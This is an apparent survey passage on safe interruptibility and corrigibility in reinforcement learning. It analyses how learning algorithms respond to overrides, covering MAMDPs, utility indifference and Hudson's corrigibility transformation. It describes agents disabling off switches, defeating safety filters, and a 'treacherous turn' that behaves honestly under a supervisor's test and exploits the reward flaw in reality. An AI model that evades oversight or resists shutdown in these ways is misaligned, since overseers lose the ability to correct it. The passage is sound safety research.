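In an ordinary MDP, the agent always carries out the action that its policy picks. Langlois and Everitt's modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds a function that can change the action in between:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π

The policy π gives the intended action, and P_A determines the executed one. The reward and the next state depend only on the executed action. If nobody interferes, P_A(a | π, s) is π(a | s). If the parcel cart always intends to deliver but an operator halts it on half of its trips through the corridor, then P_A(halt | π, corridor) = 0.5.

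The same function can represent a filter that permits only certain actions, a worn motor, or the errors from compressing a neural network to fit small hardware. It also takes the whole policy as an input, so an override can depend on what the agent would do in other situations. For example, a supervisor could test the policy in a simulator, or inspect the activity in the agent's neural network, before letting the agent act. Orseau and Armstrong's initiation function cannot represent such a supervisor because it depends only on the history.

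An agent that gets more reward when nobody overrides it can steer toward states where overrides are rarer, for example by hiding from the operator or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that do this. The agent can also shape its policy to avoid triggering the override in its current state. It might pick an action that only just satisfies a safety filter, or its network might come to look harmless to a supervisor who inspects it. A preference for such policies is an adversarial policy incentive. William Saunders and colleagues encountered this kind of problem when they used a trained filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce examples that defeated the filter.

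An algorithm can have either incentive even if the agent has no model of an operator, as long as training under different overrides produces different policies. Langlois and Everitt use a causal diagram to work out when this happens. P_A affects the reward directly, by changing the executed actions, and indirectly, through the policy that results from training. Adapting the policy to the overrides can increase the reward only where these two causal paths meet. The algorithm has a policy incentive if they meet before the policy has affected the state of the world, and a state incentive if they meet after that.

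### Four learning objectives

In an ordinary MDP, several equations have the best policy as their solution, so researchers can use whichever is easiest to compute. In a MAMDP, the solutions to these equations differ.

The most direct objective is to find the policy that earns the most:

maximize E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] over all policies π, with actions drawn from P_A

Here E is the expected value and R₀, R₁, … are the rewards at successive steps. Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying many slightly different policies, adding up the reward each one earns, and moving toward the policies that earned most. Since only the total matters, any change that reduces the reward lost to overrides counts as an improvement, whether it works by steering or by shaping the policy. This objective therefore creates both incentives. It is also the one that always selects the best policy for the actual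 world, overrides included.

Q-learning is based on the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The policy then picks the action with the highest Q-value. P_A does not appear in this equation. The reward and the next state s′ depend on the executed action a, and the maximum covers every action a′, including actions the operator never lets the agent carry out. The solution is therefore the best policy for the same world without overrides, and the algorithm has neither incentive. The two-line proof extends the 2016 result from interruptions to overrides of any kind, including those by a supervisor who inspects the policy.

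Other algorithms estimate the value of the policy the agent is following and then improve that policy. In a MAMDP, their designers have to decide which next action to use in the estimate. Virtual Sarsa uses the intended one:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π

P_A is again missing, so Virtual Sarsa has the same solution as Q-learning and has neither incentive. Orseau and Armstrong used the same update in Safe Sarsa.

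Ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Empirical Sarsa, uses the executed action:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A

These Q-values accurately predict the reward the agent will receive if it carries out a now and the overrides continue afterwards, so the agent learns to avoid states where overrides reduce its reward. But when it compares actions in its current state, it assumes that it will carry out whichever one it picks. It therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive.

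Empirical Sarsa's equation may have no solution in which the agent always picks the best action. Langlois and Everitt give an example with a single choice and a discount factor of 0.9. Actions 1 and 2 end the episode and earn 2 and −2, while action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. While the agent always picks action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the agent should switch to it. Once the agent always picks action 3, the supervisor replaces its next choice with action 2, so action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and the agent should switch back. Such an agent might never settle on a policy if the supervisor reacts to the policy.

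Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa reach their solutions under conditions on the learning rates similar to those in the 2016 work, and that Empirical Sarsa does so whenever a solution exists. All three proofs also require the agent to carry out every action in every state infinitely often, as the 2016 proofs did.

### An experiment with a supervisor who checks first

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the four objectives lead to different behavior. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly, exploit a flaw in the reward function, or abort. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality, and aborting always earns −3. Before the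 agent does the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation and forces it to abort the real task if the policy exploits the flaw there.

Each algorithm was trained 100 times for 10 million steps, and all of its runs ended with the same policy. The expected rewards in the table follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
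|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning's estimate for choosing reality is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, although the agent loses 2.6 on average. More experience does not close this gap, because Q-learning estimates the value as if there were no supervisor. Empirical Sarsa learns that the real task ends badly and chooses the simulation instead. It doesn't discover that honest work in the simulation would prevent the override, because its Q-values for the simulation include only the rewards earned there.

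The evolution strategy does learn to behave well under test and exploit the flaw in reality, though it needed orders of magnitude more training data than the others. It also earned more than the 1.8 that an agent would get by choosing reality and always working honestly. Langlois and Everitt call this behavior a kind of "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for an agent that cooperates until it can safely stop. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, since an agent that keeps getting caught makes the flaw in its reward function obvious. This advantage depends on the designers repairing the reward function, and they could instead switch to an algorithm that earns more.

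### Why on-policy and off-policy learning don't settle the matter

The older explanation of such differences comes from the off-switch gridworld, which is now mainly of historical interest. Leike and colleagues trained small networks on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. Reaching the goal earned 50 points and each step subtracted 1. An interrupted episode ran to its limit of 100 steps and scored −100, while the detour to the button that disabled the interruption lowered the score by only 4. The on-policy algorithm A2C learned to take the detour, but the off-policy algorithm Rainbow did not.

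A companion environment tested the opposite case, where ignoring a modified action is a mistake. The agent could collect gold worth 50 and, on the way, drink whisky worth 5. After drinking, it acted at random 90% of the time and took much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the next state as if it could walk straight to the gold. When Leike and colleagues gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the whisky. They attributed both results to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning, but noted that a simple modification can sometimes make an on-policy algorithm safely interruptible.

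Langlois and Everitt repeated both tests with simpler learners. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable the off switch, and they drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Virtual Sarsa behaved like Q-learning even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is currently using. In the environment with the supervisor, the three on-policy algorithms learned three different policies. An algorithm's response therefore depends on whether its estimates use intended or executed actions, and on whether it optimizes anything beyond those estimates.

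When they repeated the experiments, Langlois and Everitt shrank the whisky grid and biased the drunken moves away from the goal, so that drinking would still do enough harm. They also added a cell to the off-switch grid, because an override in a MAMDP can depend only on the current state and the policy, not on whether an interruption has already begun. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa on this grid alternated between strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attributed to a fixed learning rate.

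No algorithm passed both tests, but a designer can get the right behavior in both by choosing which action the agent records. If the agent records the executed action after an interruption, Q-learning ignores the off switch. If it records the intended action after drinking, Q-learning treats the drunken moves as part of the environment and avoids the whisky. This works only if the modification depends only on the state and the agent's policy in that state, which rules out a supervisor who tests the policy in other states.

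### PPO and other actor-critic methods

Langlois and Everitt did not analyze most of the methods that a large experience-driven agent would probably use, so we have to infer from the update rules how those methods would respond to interruptions.

In an actor-critic method, one part of the agent, the actor, chooses actions, while another part, the critic, estimates the reward to be expected from each state. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. The difference is called the advantage, A. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also limits how far one update can change the policy. The actor maximizes

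E[min(η × A, clip(η, 0.8, 1.2) × A)]

where η is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The limits can vary, but these are typical values.

The critic in standard PPO learns from the rewards that followed each state, even when an interruption cut them short. Suppose the operator halts the cart on half of its corridor trips, and the cart currently takes each route equally often. Entering the corridor is then worth 4.5 and entering the yard 8.1, so the critic values the loading bay at their average, 6.3. The corridor's advantage is −1.8 and the yard's is +1.8, so PPO would shift the cart toward the yard. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, PPO has a state incentive, like Empirical Sarsa.

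Conrad and colleagues trained their drone with a modified PPO that sets the advantage to zero on every step where a supervisor has control, so the actor isn't rewarded or penalized for actions it didn't carry out. But the critic still learns from interrupted flights, and the actor is still penalized for the steps that led up to an interruption. With this change, the cart would learn nothing from the halt itself but would still learn not to enter the corridor. The drone had little chance to show such avoidance because its training interruptions began at randomly chosen steps and were no more likely in one part of the airspace than another.

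A designer could remove the incentive by having the critic estimate Q-values using a next action drawn from the actor's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Standard soft actor-critic, a popular method in robotics, already does this. It should therefore ignore interruptions if its stored experience contains the executed actions and it still gets some uninterrupted experience of every important state.

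It remains unclear how policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, respond to a supervisor who reacts to the policy. Langlois and Everitt tested the simplest member of the family, REINFORCE, on three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The test modified the agent's actions so that the more probability the policy gave an action, the less likely the agent was to carry it out. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ignored this modification, put all their probability on the best action, and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy put 65% on the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE divided its probability almost equally between the two better actions and earned −0.54, less than Q-learning and Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behavior to future work.

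### Multi-step returns and planning

Many agents that use Q-learning speed it up by adding together the rewards from several steps before they turn to an estimate. A two-step target looks like this:

r + γ × r′ + γ² × max Q(s″, a″)

Here r′ is the reward for the action the agent took in the next state. When an operator halts the cart in the corridor, r′ is 0 and the trip ends, so the target for entering the corridor is 0, whereas one-step Q-learning would have used 9. If the operator halts half of the trips, the two-step target averages 4.5 and the cart takes the yard. An algorithm called off-policy can therefore acquire the incentive that the theorems rule out.

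Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, but Leike and colleagues set the number of steps to one to avoid "partial on-policy behavior". With three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Their off-switch result is therefore little evidence of how Rainbow behaves in its usual form. A designer could keep most of the learning speed by cutting each return off just before the first override and using the Q-value there. For the halted cart, that would restore the target of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

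MuZero, a DeepMind system, learns a model of its world and plans with it. The model predicts each action's reward and a summary of the next state. The system searches through sequences of actions and, where the search stops, uses a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. If the agent records the actions actually executed, the model should learn separate consequences for delivering and for halting, so interruptions would not distort its predictions. But MuZero learns the estimate of later reward from the rewards it received, often over many steps, and interruptions reduce those rewards.

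Planning from the loading bay, such a cart would value the corridor at 9 if its search reached the delivery, but only 4.5 if the search stopped at the corridor. Whether it avoided interruption could depend on how far ahead it searched. On a task that takes months, almost all of the reward lies beyond any search, so the agent's choices would depend mostly on the value estimate. This is an inference from MuZero's design, and an experiment could check it by varying the search depth.

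Selecting agents by reward can also undo the choice of an algorithm that ignores interruptions. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyzes MAMDPs with a different kind of causal diagram, notes that it is generally suboptimal for an agent to ignore what it knows about how its decisions may be overridden. Suppose a company trains many Q-learning agents with different settings and keeps those that earn the most reward while operators are interrupting them. This selection works like an evolution strategy. It would favor settings that let interruptions affect the estimates, such as three-step returns, even if nobody wanted that. To avoid this, the company would have to compare the agents on periods without interruptions.

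### Power cuts, lost time and penalties

Q-learning ignores an override only if the override changes nothing but P_A. The Bellman equation contains the reward and the next-state probabilities, so Q-learning responds to anything that changes either of them.

This is why power cuts lower the value of delivering in the corridor, just as frequent flooding would. An operator can avoid this if the agent has an action with the same effect as the interruption. For example, when Conrad and colleagues' drone loses its radio link, it flies straight on until the link returns. It would do the same if it chose not to turn, so that choice can be recorded.

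*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends graduated interventions, from throttling and pausing an agent to isolating it and finally terminating it. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. These are sensible ways to limit damage, but a learning agent could easily perceive most of them as changes in its environment. Throttling slows its actions, isolation makes its messages fail, and reversal undoes its finished work.

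Even a harmless pause can have this effect if it uses up time. Suppose the cart has four hours left in its shift and earns 10 an hour, without discounting. The operator switches it off for an hour half the times it enters the corridor, and its record leaves out the pause. Entering the corridor then seems to lead to a state with four hours left half the time and three hours left the other half, so entering is worth 35 instead of 40. If the yard route loses 2 in deliveries, it is worth 38, and a Q-learning cart will prefer it.

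In this example the designers could repair the record by showing the cart arriving in the corridor with four hours left, followed by a separate "paused" entry that leads to the later state. If "paused" is not an action that the cart can choose, its low value never enters the maximum. This repair doesn't help an algorithm that learns from total reward, since the lost hour still lowers the total.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent that learned to avoid losing reward to interruptions. The agent earned reward by staying on a blue cell, and pressing a big red button moved it off that cell. By trial and error, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and return, for a total reward of 9,945, slightly below the maximum without interruptions. The paper proposes giving the agent a virtual world while the button is pressed. With this change, the agent's real body moved away, but its inputs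 still showed the blue cell, so it lost no reward and learned to stay on the cell. The method needs a simulation that can stand in for the world during an interruption, which is easy to provide on a grid but much harder for an agent running a laboratory.

An override can also affect learning through the reward, sometimes by design. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared safety layers that change any action they cannot verify as safe. Replacing such actions performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for each intervention improved training further. Suppose the cart gets a penalty of 5 whenever the operator halts it, which again happens half the time. If the record assigns the penalty to the halt, delivering is still worth 10 and Q-learning ignores the penalty. If the record assigns it to the intended delivery,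 delivering is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the cart stays away.

The penalty attached to a layer that blocks collisions is there to teach the agent to avoid situations that trigger the layer. Safe interruptibility is meant to prevent the agent from learning to avoid a stop button in the same way. An agent with both would need a record that distinguishes the two kinds of override.

### Several agents learning at once

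When several agents learn side by side, each can also learn from interruptions of the others. Bob's car learned in this way to follow Adam's too closely. It received a small penalty for doing so, but the benefit was larger because following closely kept Adam from braking and slowing both cars. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious Adam could use the same effect to teach Bob's car dangerous habits.

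The 2016 definition doesn't carry over to this case, because it compares an agent's policy with the best one. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and most algorithms come with no guarantee that the group will settle on anything. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore proposed dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each step of learning instead of the final result. It has two conditions, which must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

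- There is a schedule on which θ, the probability that an agent complies, rises to 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
- Given the current Q-values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update to the Q-values does not depend on θ.

Interruptions may still affect how often the agents visit each state, and so which of several possible patterns of behavior the group settles into.

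The exploration condition becomes harder to meet as the number of agents grows. In the worst case, an operator interrupts every agent at every step, and the agents try a new combination of actions only when all of them explore and ignore their buttons at once. With two agents, four unlikely events must happen together, since each agent must both explore and ignore its button. If all four probabilities shrink at the same rate, each can shrink no faster than 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of visits to the state. After 10,000 visits, each agent would still ignore about 10% of presses, compared with 1% for a single agent on the corresponding schedule.

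Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet the other condition. Such an agent keeps a separate Q-value for each combination of actions. Bob's car would have one value for following closely while Adam's car brakes, and another for following closely while Adam's car drives on. Given both cars' actions, the reward and the next state don't depend on whether Adam or his car's software chose to brake. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that such agents satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule, such as Q-learning.

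This guarantee covers what the agents learn about each combination of actions, but not how they choose between them. To choose a following distance, Bob's car has to predict whether Adam's car will brake. If Bob's car learns to predict that Adam's car won't brake when it is close behind, it can follow too closely even though interruptions haven't affected its Q-values. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that anticipating other agents brings back the dependence on interruptions. They say the definition would have to cover every quantity the policy depends on, not only the Q-values.

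Agents that observe only their own actions cannot even meet the original definition. The proof uses a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn 1 if their choices match. Interruptions make agent A play 0 and agent B play 1, and each agent obeys them with probability θ. If B also currently prefers 1, it plays 0 only when it ignores the interruption, explores, and picks 0 at random. If B explores on 20% of steps, A's choice of 0 earns a reward 10% of the time when θ is 0, but only 1% of the time when θ is 0.9. Because A does not observe B's actions, it can only learn a lower value for playing 0.

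El Mhamdi and colleagues fixed this by giving every agent a signal at the end of each step that shows whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then delete every step with an interruption. Deletion can bias a learner if the operator interrupts in response to bad outcomes, but here the interruption is decided before the outcome occurs. Given the state and the actions, a step with a good outcome is therefore as likely to be deleted as one with a bad outcome. Adam's reluctance to brake causes no problem because the distance between the cars is part of the state.

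With this repair, Bob's car learns as if Adam never took over. Following too closely brings only the penalty, so the car keeps its distance. But it also discards its experience of a human braking in front of it, and must rely on what it learned when Adam's car braked by itself. As θ rises, the agents keep less data from the states where operators interrupt most.

Cars from different manufacturers would have to share the signal, and so would software agents from different companies. An agent without the signal would treat the interruptions of thousands of other agents as facts about the world. El Mhamdi and colleagues also proved their results only for agents that store every Q-value in a table. They expected that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggested that training the network more often on experience from long after the last interruption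 would probably help.

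## Compensating an agent for reward lost to correction

An agent can leave interruptions out of its estimates only if it records them as its own actions, and even then it may foresee them when it plans. Utility indifference instead lets the agent count the reward it loses to interruptions, then gives it extra reward to make up the loss.

### Armstrong's detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. A very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it valued its own destruction as highly as success, taking control would bring it no benefit, and a plan without that step would be simpler and less likely to fail.

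To produce this indifference, Armstrong placed a random event, such as a quantum measurement, between the button and the explosives. The event almost always lets the signal through but has a small chance of blocking it. If u is the AI's original utility for an outcome, its new utility v is:

v = u, if the event blocks the signal

v = u − U₁ + U₀, if the event lets the signal through

Among outcomes that share the same history up to the event, U₁ is the average utility of those in which the signal gets through, and U₀ is the average utility of those in which the event blocks it. If the AI expects 10 when the signal fails and 0 when the explosives go off, an explosion now counts as 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. Armstrong proved that, before the event, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the chance that the signal gets through. Designers can therefore make that chance very close to 1. They can't safely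 make it exactly 1, because U₀ would then be an average over impossible outcomes, which requires dividing zero by zero.

The designers need access to u but don't need to understand it. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) compared utility indifference with making the AI believe that nobody will ever press the button. That belief is hard to define, and a false belief could have unpredictable effects in a very capable system. Utility indifference changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

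### A payment that depends on the agent's actions

Fixed compensation stops working when the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that wins the lottery expects to gain more by continuing to run, so it has a new reason to prevent its shutdown. After a large loss, the agent has a reason to cause its shutdown.

They therefore made the payment depend on a₁, the action the agent takes before any press. In their three-step model, U_N is the agent's ordinary utility and U_S is its utility for shutting down:

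U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁), if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

The payment f equals the utility the agent would expect without a press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected utility of a₁ is then E[U_N | no press, a₁] whether or not somebody presses the button, so the probability of a press does not affect the agent's decision.

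In the earlier example, deceiving the programmers cuts the chance of a press from one half to one tenth but lowers the agent's reward for continuing from 10 to 9. With this compensation, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will not give up any reward, however little, to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, because by then the compensation is fixed and only U_S can affect its choice.

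Armstrong's 2015 paper extends the method to goal updates. When the operator replaces the utility function u with v, the agent's utility becomes:

v − E[v | the update goes through] + E[u | something blocks the update]

Suppose the parcel cart expects a reward of 10 from making deliveries and, after an update, will expect 3 from tidying shelves. If v is its reward from tidying, its utility after the update is v − 3 + 10. This averages 10, so the cart gains nothing by blocking the update or hurrying it along. The −3 and +10 are constants, so after the update the cart tries to maximize v like any other agent with that goal.

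Until the update arrives, however, the agent plans as if it will never come. If the cart can earn 5 from a delivery now or 6 by waiting until after the update, it waits. By then the update has changed its goal from deliveries to tidying shelves, so it earns neither. Before the update, it would also wreck the shelves it will soon have to tidy if that helped it deliver one more parcel. Armstrong accepts this behavior as a consequence of indifference, though possibly an undesirable one.

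### Broken buttons, successors and bad news

An agent that is indifferent to whether the stop button is pressed is also indifferent to whether the button works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that obeys the stop button takes slightly more effort to write, so the agent's ordinary utility is 9.99 instead of 10. After a press, the shutdown utility is 0 if the machinery stops safely and −1,000 if it keeps running.

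The payment cancels this difference. It is 9.99 − 0 = 9.99 with the obedient software and 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 with the disobedient software. After a press, the agent ends up with 9.99 if it wrote the obedient software and 10 if it wrote the disobedient software, so it writes the disobedient software to gain 0.01. The same calculation applies to a successor that ignores shutdown commands.

Armstrong acknowledges that an indifferent agent might also dismantle the button's mechanism if it needed the raw materials, and concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures. Instructing the agent to preserve the shutdown mechanism above all else would be a poor solution. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might then use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

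Their formula also gives the agent a motive to get the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The agent receives this amount after tails as well, so building the arm raises its expected utility from 5 to 10.

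Soares and colleagues suggest that a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. Armstrong's 2010 formula already seems to avoid the coin trick. It compares outcomes that share the same history up to the random event, and by then the coin has landed tails, so the compensation is 0.

A learning agent could similarly receive the estimated value of the state it was in when the operator stopped it. But this compensation would depend on the agent's estimate, so the agent could gain by inflating that estimate. For example, if it could choose which experience to train its estimator on, it would do best to pick its most successful days. Hudson's post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* lists this incentive for agents to manipulate their own beliefs as one of the main problems with utility indifference.

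### Errors in the estimated payment

Even an honest estimate of the payment can be wrong. Soares and colleagues note that designers may not know the agent's expected utility when they build it, but they don't analyze a learner that has to estimate the payment. The analysis below is a new derivation from their idea.

Let V be the true value of carrying on, C the payment for stopping and p the probability of a stop. The agent's expected reward is:

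(1 − p) × V + p × C = V + p × (C − V)

If the compensation exactly equals the reward the agent would have earned by carrying on, the probability p of being stopped has no effect on its expected total. If carrying on is worth 10 but is estimated at 12, the agent gains 2 from each stop, so it would give up any amount of reward less than 2 to turn a certain escape into a certain stop. If the estimate is 8, it gains 2 by avoiding the stop.

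Smaller changes in the probability of a stop are worth proportionally less to the agent. With compensation of 8, cutting that probability from 50% to 10% gains the agent 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so it wouldn't give up 1 unit of reward to do it. This fits a remark by Soares and colleagues that rough compensation may be enough while manipulation requires a large sacrifice, but that the compensation has to become more accurate as that sacrifice shrinks.

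A Q-learning agent would learn that stops bring 12 and carrying on brings 10, without needing to know that the payment is wrong. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out either. If the payment is 12 in half of the states and 8 in the other half, the agent will seek stops where it is 12 and avoid them where it is 8.

Overestimates may also last longer than underestimates. Suppose the correct payment is 10 and the estimator learns only from runs in which the agent continues. If the payment is 8, the agent avoids being stopped, and the resulting data will raise the estimate to 10. But if the payment is 12, the agent gets itself stopped, so the estimator receives no new data to correct the error.

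The problem is worse if the compensation equals the highest Q-value in the state and the agent can cause a stop. For example, an agent that expects 12 causes the stop and receives 12, which confirms its estimate. To prevent this, designers could base the compensation only on the value of continuing and ensure the agent sometimes continues in every state.

Compensating a long-lived agent requires a very accurate estimate of the reward it would lose by being stopped. If it earns 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.999, continuing is worth 1,000. An estimate that is 1% too low would let the agent gain 10 by avoiding a stop, as much as it earns in ten steps. And if the agent keeps improving, compensation based on last month's performance will be too low, so its motive to avoid a stop will grow along with its abilities.

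### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes a method that doesn't require a payment to match the value of carrying on. It starts from any reward function and discount factor, which Hudson together calls a goal, and changes the goal in four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse goal updates, including shutdown, at no cost. Every choice now combines an ordinary action with a decision to accept or refuse any update that arrives.
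2. Score each choice by the total reward that its ordinary action would be expected to earn under the original goal if the agent refused updates. Give this score even if the agent accepts them.
3. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about its current score.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, whenever the agent chooses to accept updates.

In symbols, the new reward for taking action a is:

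R = Q(s, a and refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates

R = Q(s, a and refuse) if it refuses them

Suppose a task is worth 10 and unplugging the stop signal reduces the agent's reward by 1. The operator is certain to send the signal unless the agent unplugs it, and δ is 0.5.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task and refuse the stop | 10 | 10 |
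| Do the task and accept the stop | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the signal and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the signal and accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Both agents start the task, but the original would refuse the stop and the transformed agent accepts it. The transformed agent gains nothing by unplugging, because refusing would protect the task without losing any reward. It also gains nothing by refusing, because accepting gives the same score plus the bonus. The agent gets the bonus whether or not a signal arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

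The method depends on the option to refuse. Without it, doing the task would be worth 0 and unplugging the signal 9, so a score based on those values would preserve the motive to unplug. The method also depends on the discount factor of 0, because an agent that cared about later scores would lose them by accepting a shutdown.

An overestimate no longer gives the agent an incentive to be stopped. If the agent values the task at 12 instead of 10, the scores for refusing and accepting a stop both rise by 2, and accepting still scores 0.5 higher. Errors can still change whether the agent does the task or unplugs the signal.

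Hudson also issues the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out. If the agent then tampers with its beliefs or goal, it can't change the current reward, and it doesn't care about later ones. This removes the motive to inflate its estimates.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson defines corrigibility more narrowly than Soares and colleagues do. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels left its goal unchanged. A designated channel is a signal the designers have chosen for updates, such as a stop button or a code phrase.

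The main theorem is that the transformation turns any goal into a corrigible one, provided the goal's reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has. This condition excludes an agent that values keeping its goal as an end in itself.

The theorem also shows that the transformation doesn't reduce performance, but this result also requires that what happens next depend on the agent's actions and not on its goal, except that some goals may be more likely to survive. The transformed agent then has an optimal policy that takes the same ordinary actions as the original agent's and earns the same expected reward until the first update signal. The condition fails if people treat an agent differently because they know its goal. Hudson expects this would usually help the transformed agent, since people may be more willing to cooperate with it.

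The same construction gives the agent no reason to avoid an override partway through an action, but also no reason to keep its stop button working. The cart would still drive through the corridor and break its signal cable, because the corridor remains the more valuable route with refusal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as an unintended side effect.

Hudson extends the transformation to successors. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, so it loses nothing by making them corrigible. It receives a penalty larger than any difference between Q-values if it creates an incorrigible agent. This would prevent the agent from choosing disobedient software on the building site, but only if the designers can recognize every action that creates an agent. Hudson doubts that anyone can define such actions completely, and suggests starting with actions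 that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

### Two gridworld experiments

Hudson compared five kinds of actor-critic agent: a standard one, one that received a small bonus for accepting updates, one that received a large bonus, one that could not refuse updates, and one that used the transformation.

In one experiment, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal that gave a reward of 32. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down unless the agent had pressed a button to disable that tile. Only one tile was a designated channel, so the agent was supposed to disable the other tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one.

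Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. The transformed agent accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs when both tiles were active at the start, and in 92% when only the designated tile was. Both rates are close to the maximum, since the signal arrived only 90% of the time. None of the other agents accepted the designated shutdown in as many as 10% of runs. The agent that couldn't refuse disabled the designated tile in 62.5% and 80% of runs in those two settings, as expected from the unplugging example. When the designated tile was off from the start, the transformed agent always reached the goal.

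The other experiment tested a goal update. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each piece of fruit it picked, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it had a 90% chance of triggering an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. The standard agent learned to refuse the update. In the world with the most fruit, it picked 7.8 pieces of supervised fruit per test, while the agent that couldn't refuse picked 0.3. Because that agent avoided supervision, it also picked less ripe fruit, 5.4 pieces instead of 8.1.

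The transformed agent accepted the update in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on how much fruit there was. The agent with a large bonus did almost as well where fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but its rate fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. It also often passed up adjacent ripe fruit to look for supervised fruit, because it earned its bonus only when an update took place.

Hudson also found that describing a transformed goal in a prompt made language models much less likely to disable a monitor.

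The gridworld results support the theory, but the agents had an easier problem than a continual learner would. Hudson pretrained them, so they could learn the value of refusing correction before they learned to accept it. The pretraining used 512 episodes of good routes with shutdown refused for the tile world, and 131,072 episodes without updates for the fruit world.

### Learning what refusal is worth

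Once an agent accepts every update, it no longer sees what would have happened if it had refused. Hudson's main answer is that the agent receives no update signal on most steps. On those steps, accepting and refusing have the same consequences, so the agent can use the experience to improve its estimates for both.

The agent also needs some experience of refusing a real signal. Hudson proposes that accepting a signal should take effect only with some probability, which rises during training. This keeps the estimated value of refusal based on actual outcomes. Hudson conjectures that the share of ignored updates could fall to zero. Each request can have its own random draw, as in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, so the agent would rarely ignore a repeated request.

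When the agent accepts an update partway through a task, its estimator must stop counting rewards at that point and add the estimated value of continuing with updates refused. A mistake in this step can bring back the motive to unplug the signal. Suppose the estimator wrongly counts each task that ends in an accepted stop as worth 0. If stops end a share c of the tasks, the estimated value of a task is 10 × (1 − c), which is less than the 9 from unplugging once c exceeds 10%.

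Steps without signals may also be unrepresentative, because operators tend to intervene when something unusual is happening, which leaves mostly ordinary work. If an operator stops a laboratory agent every time it starts a certain reaction, the agent can only guess what finishing the reaction would earn, unless it sometimes ignores the stop. A continual learner would need new evidence from ignored stops whenever its world changed, so its estimates could go out of date if it began to obey every stop.

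### When disabling the signal is free

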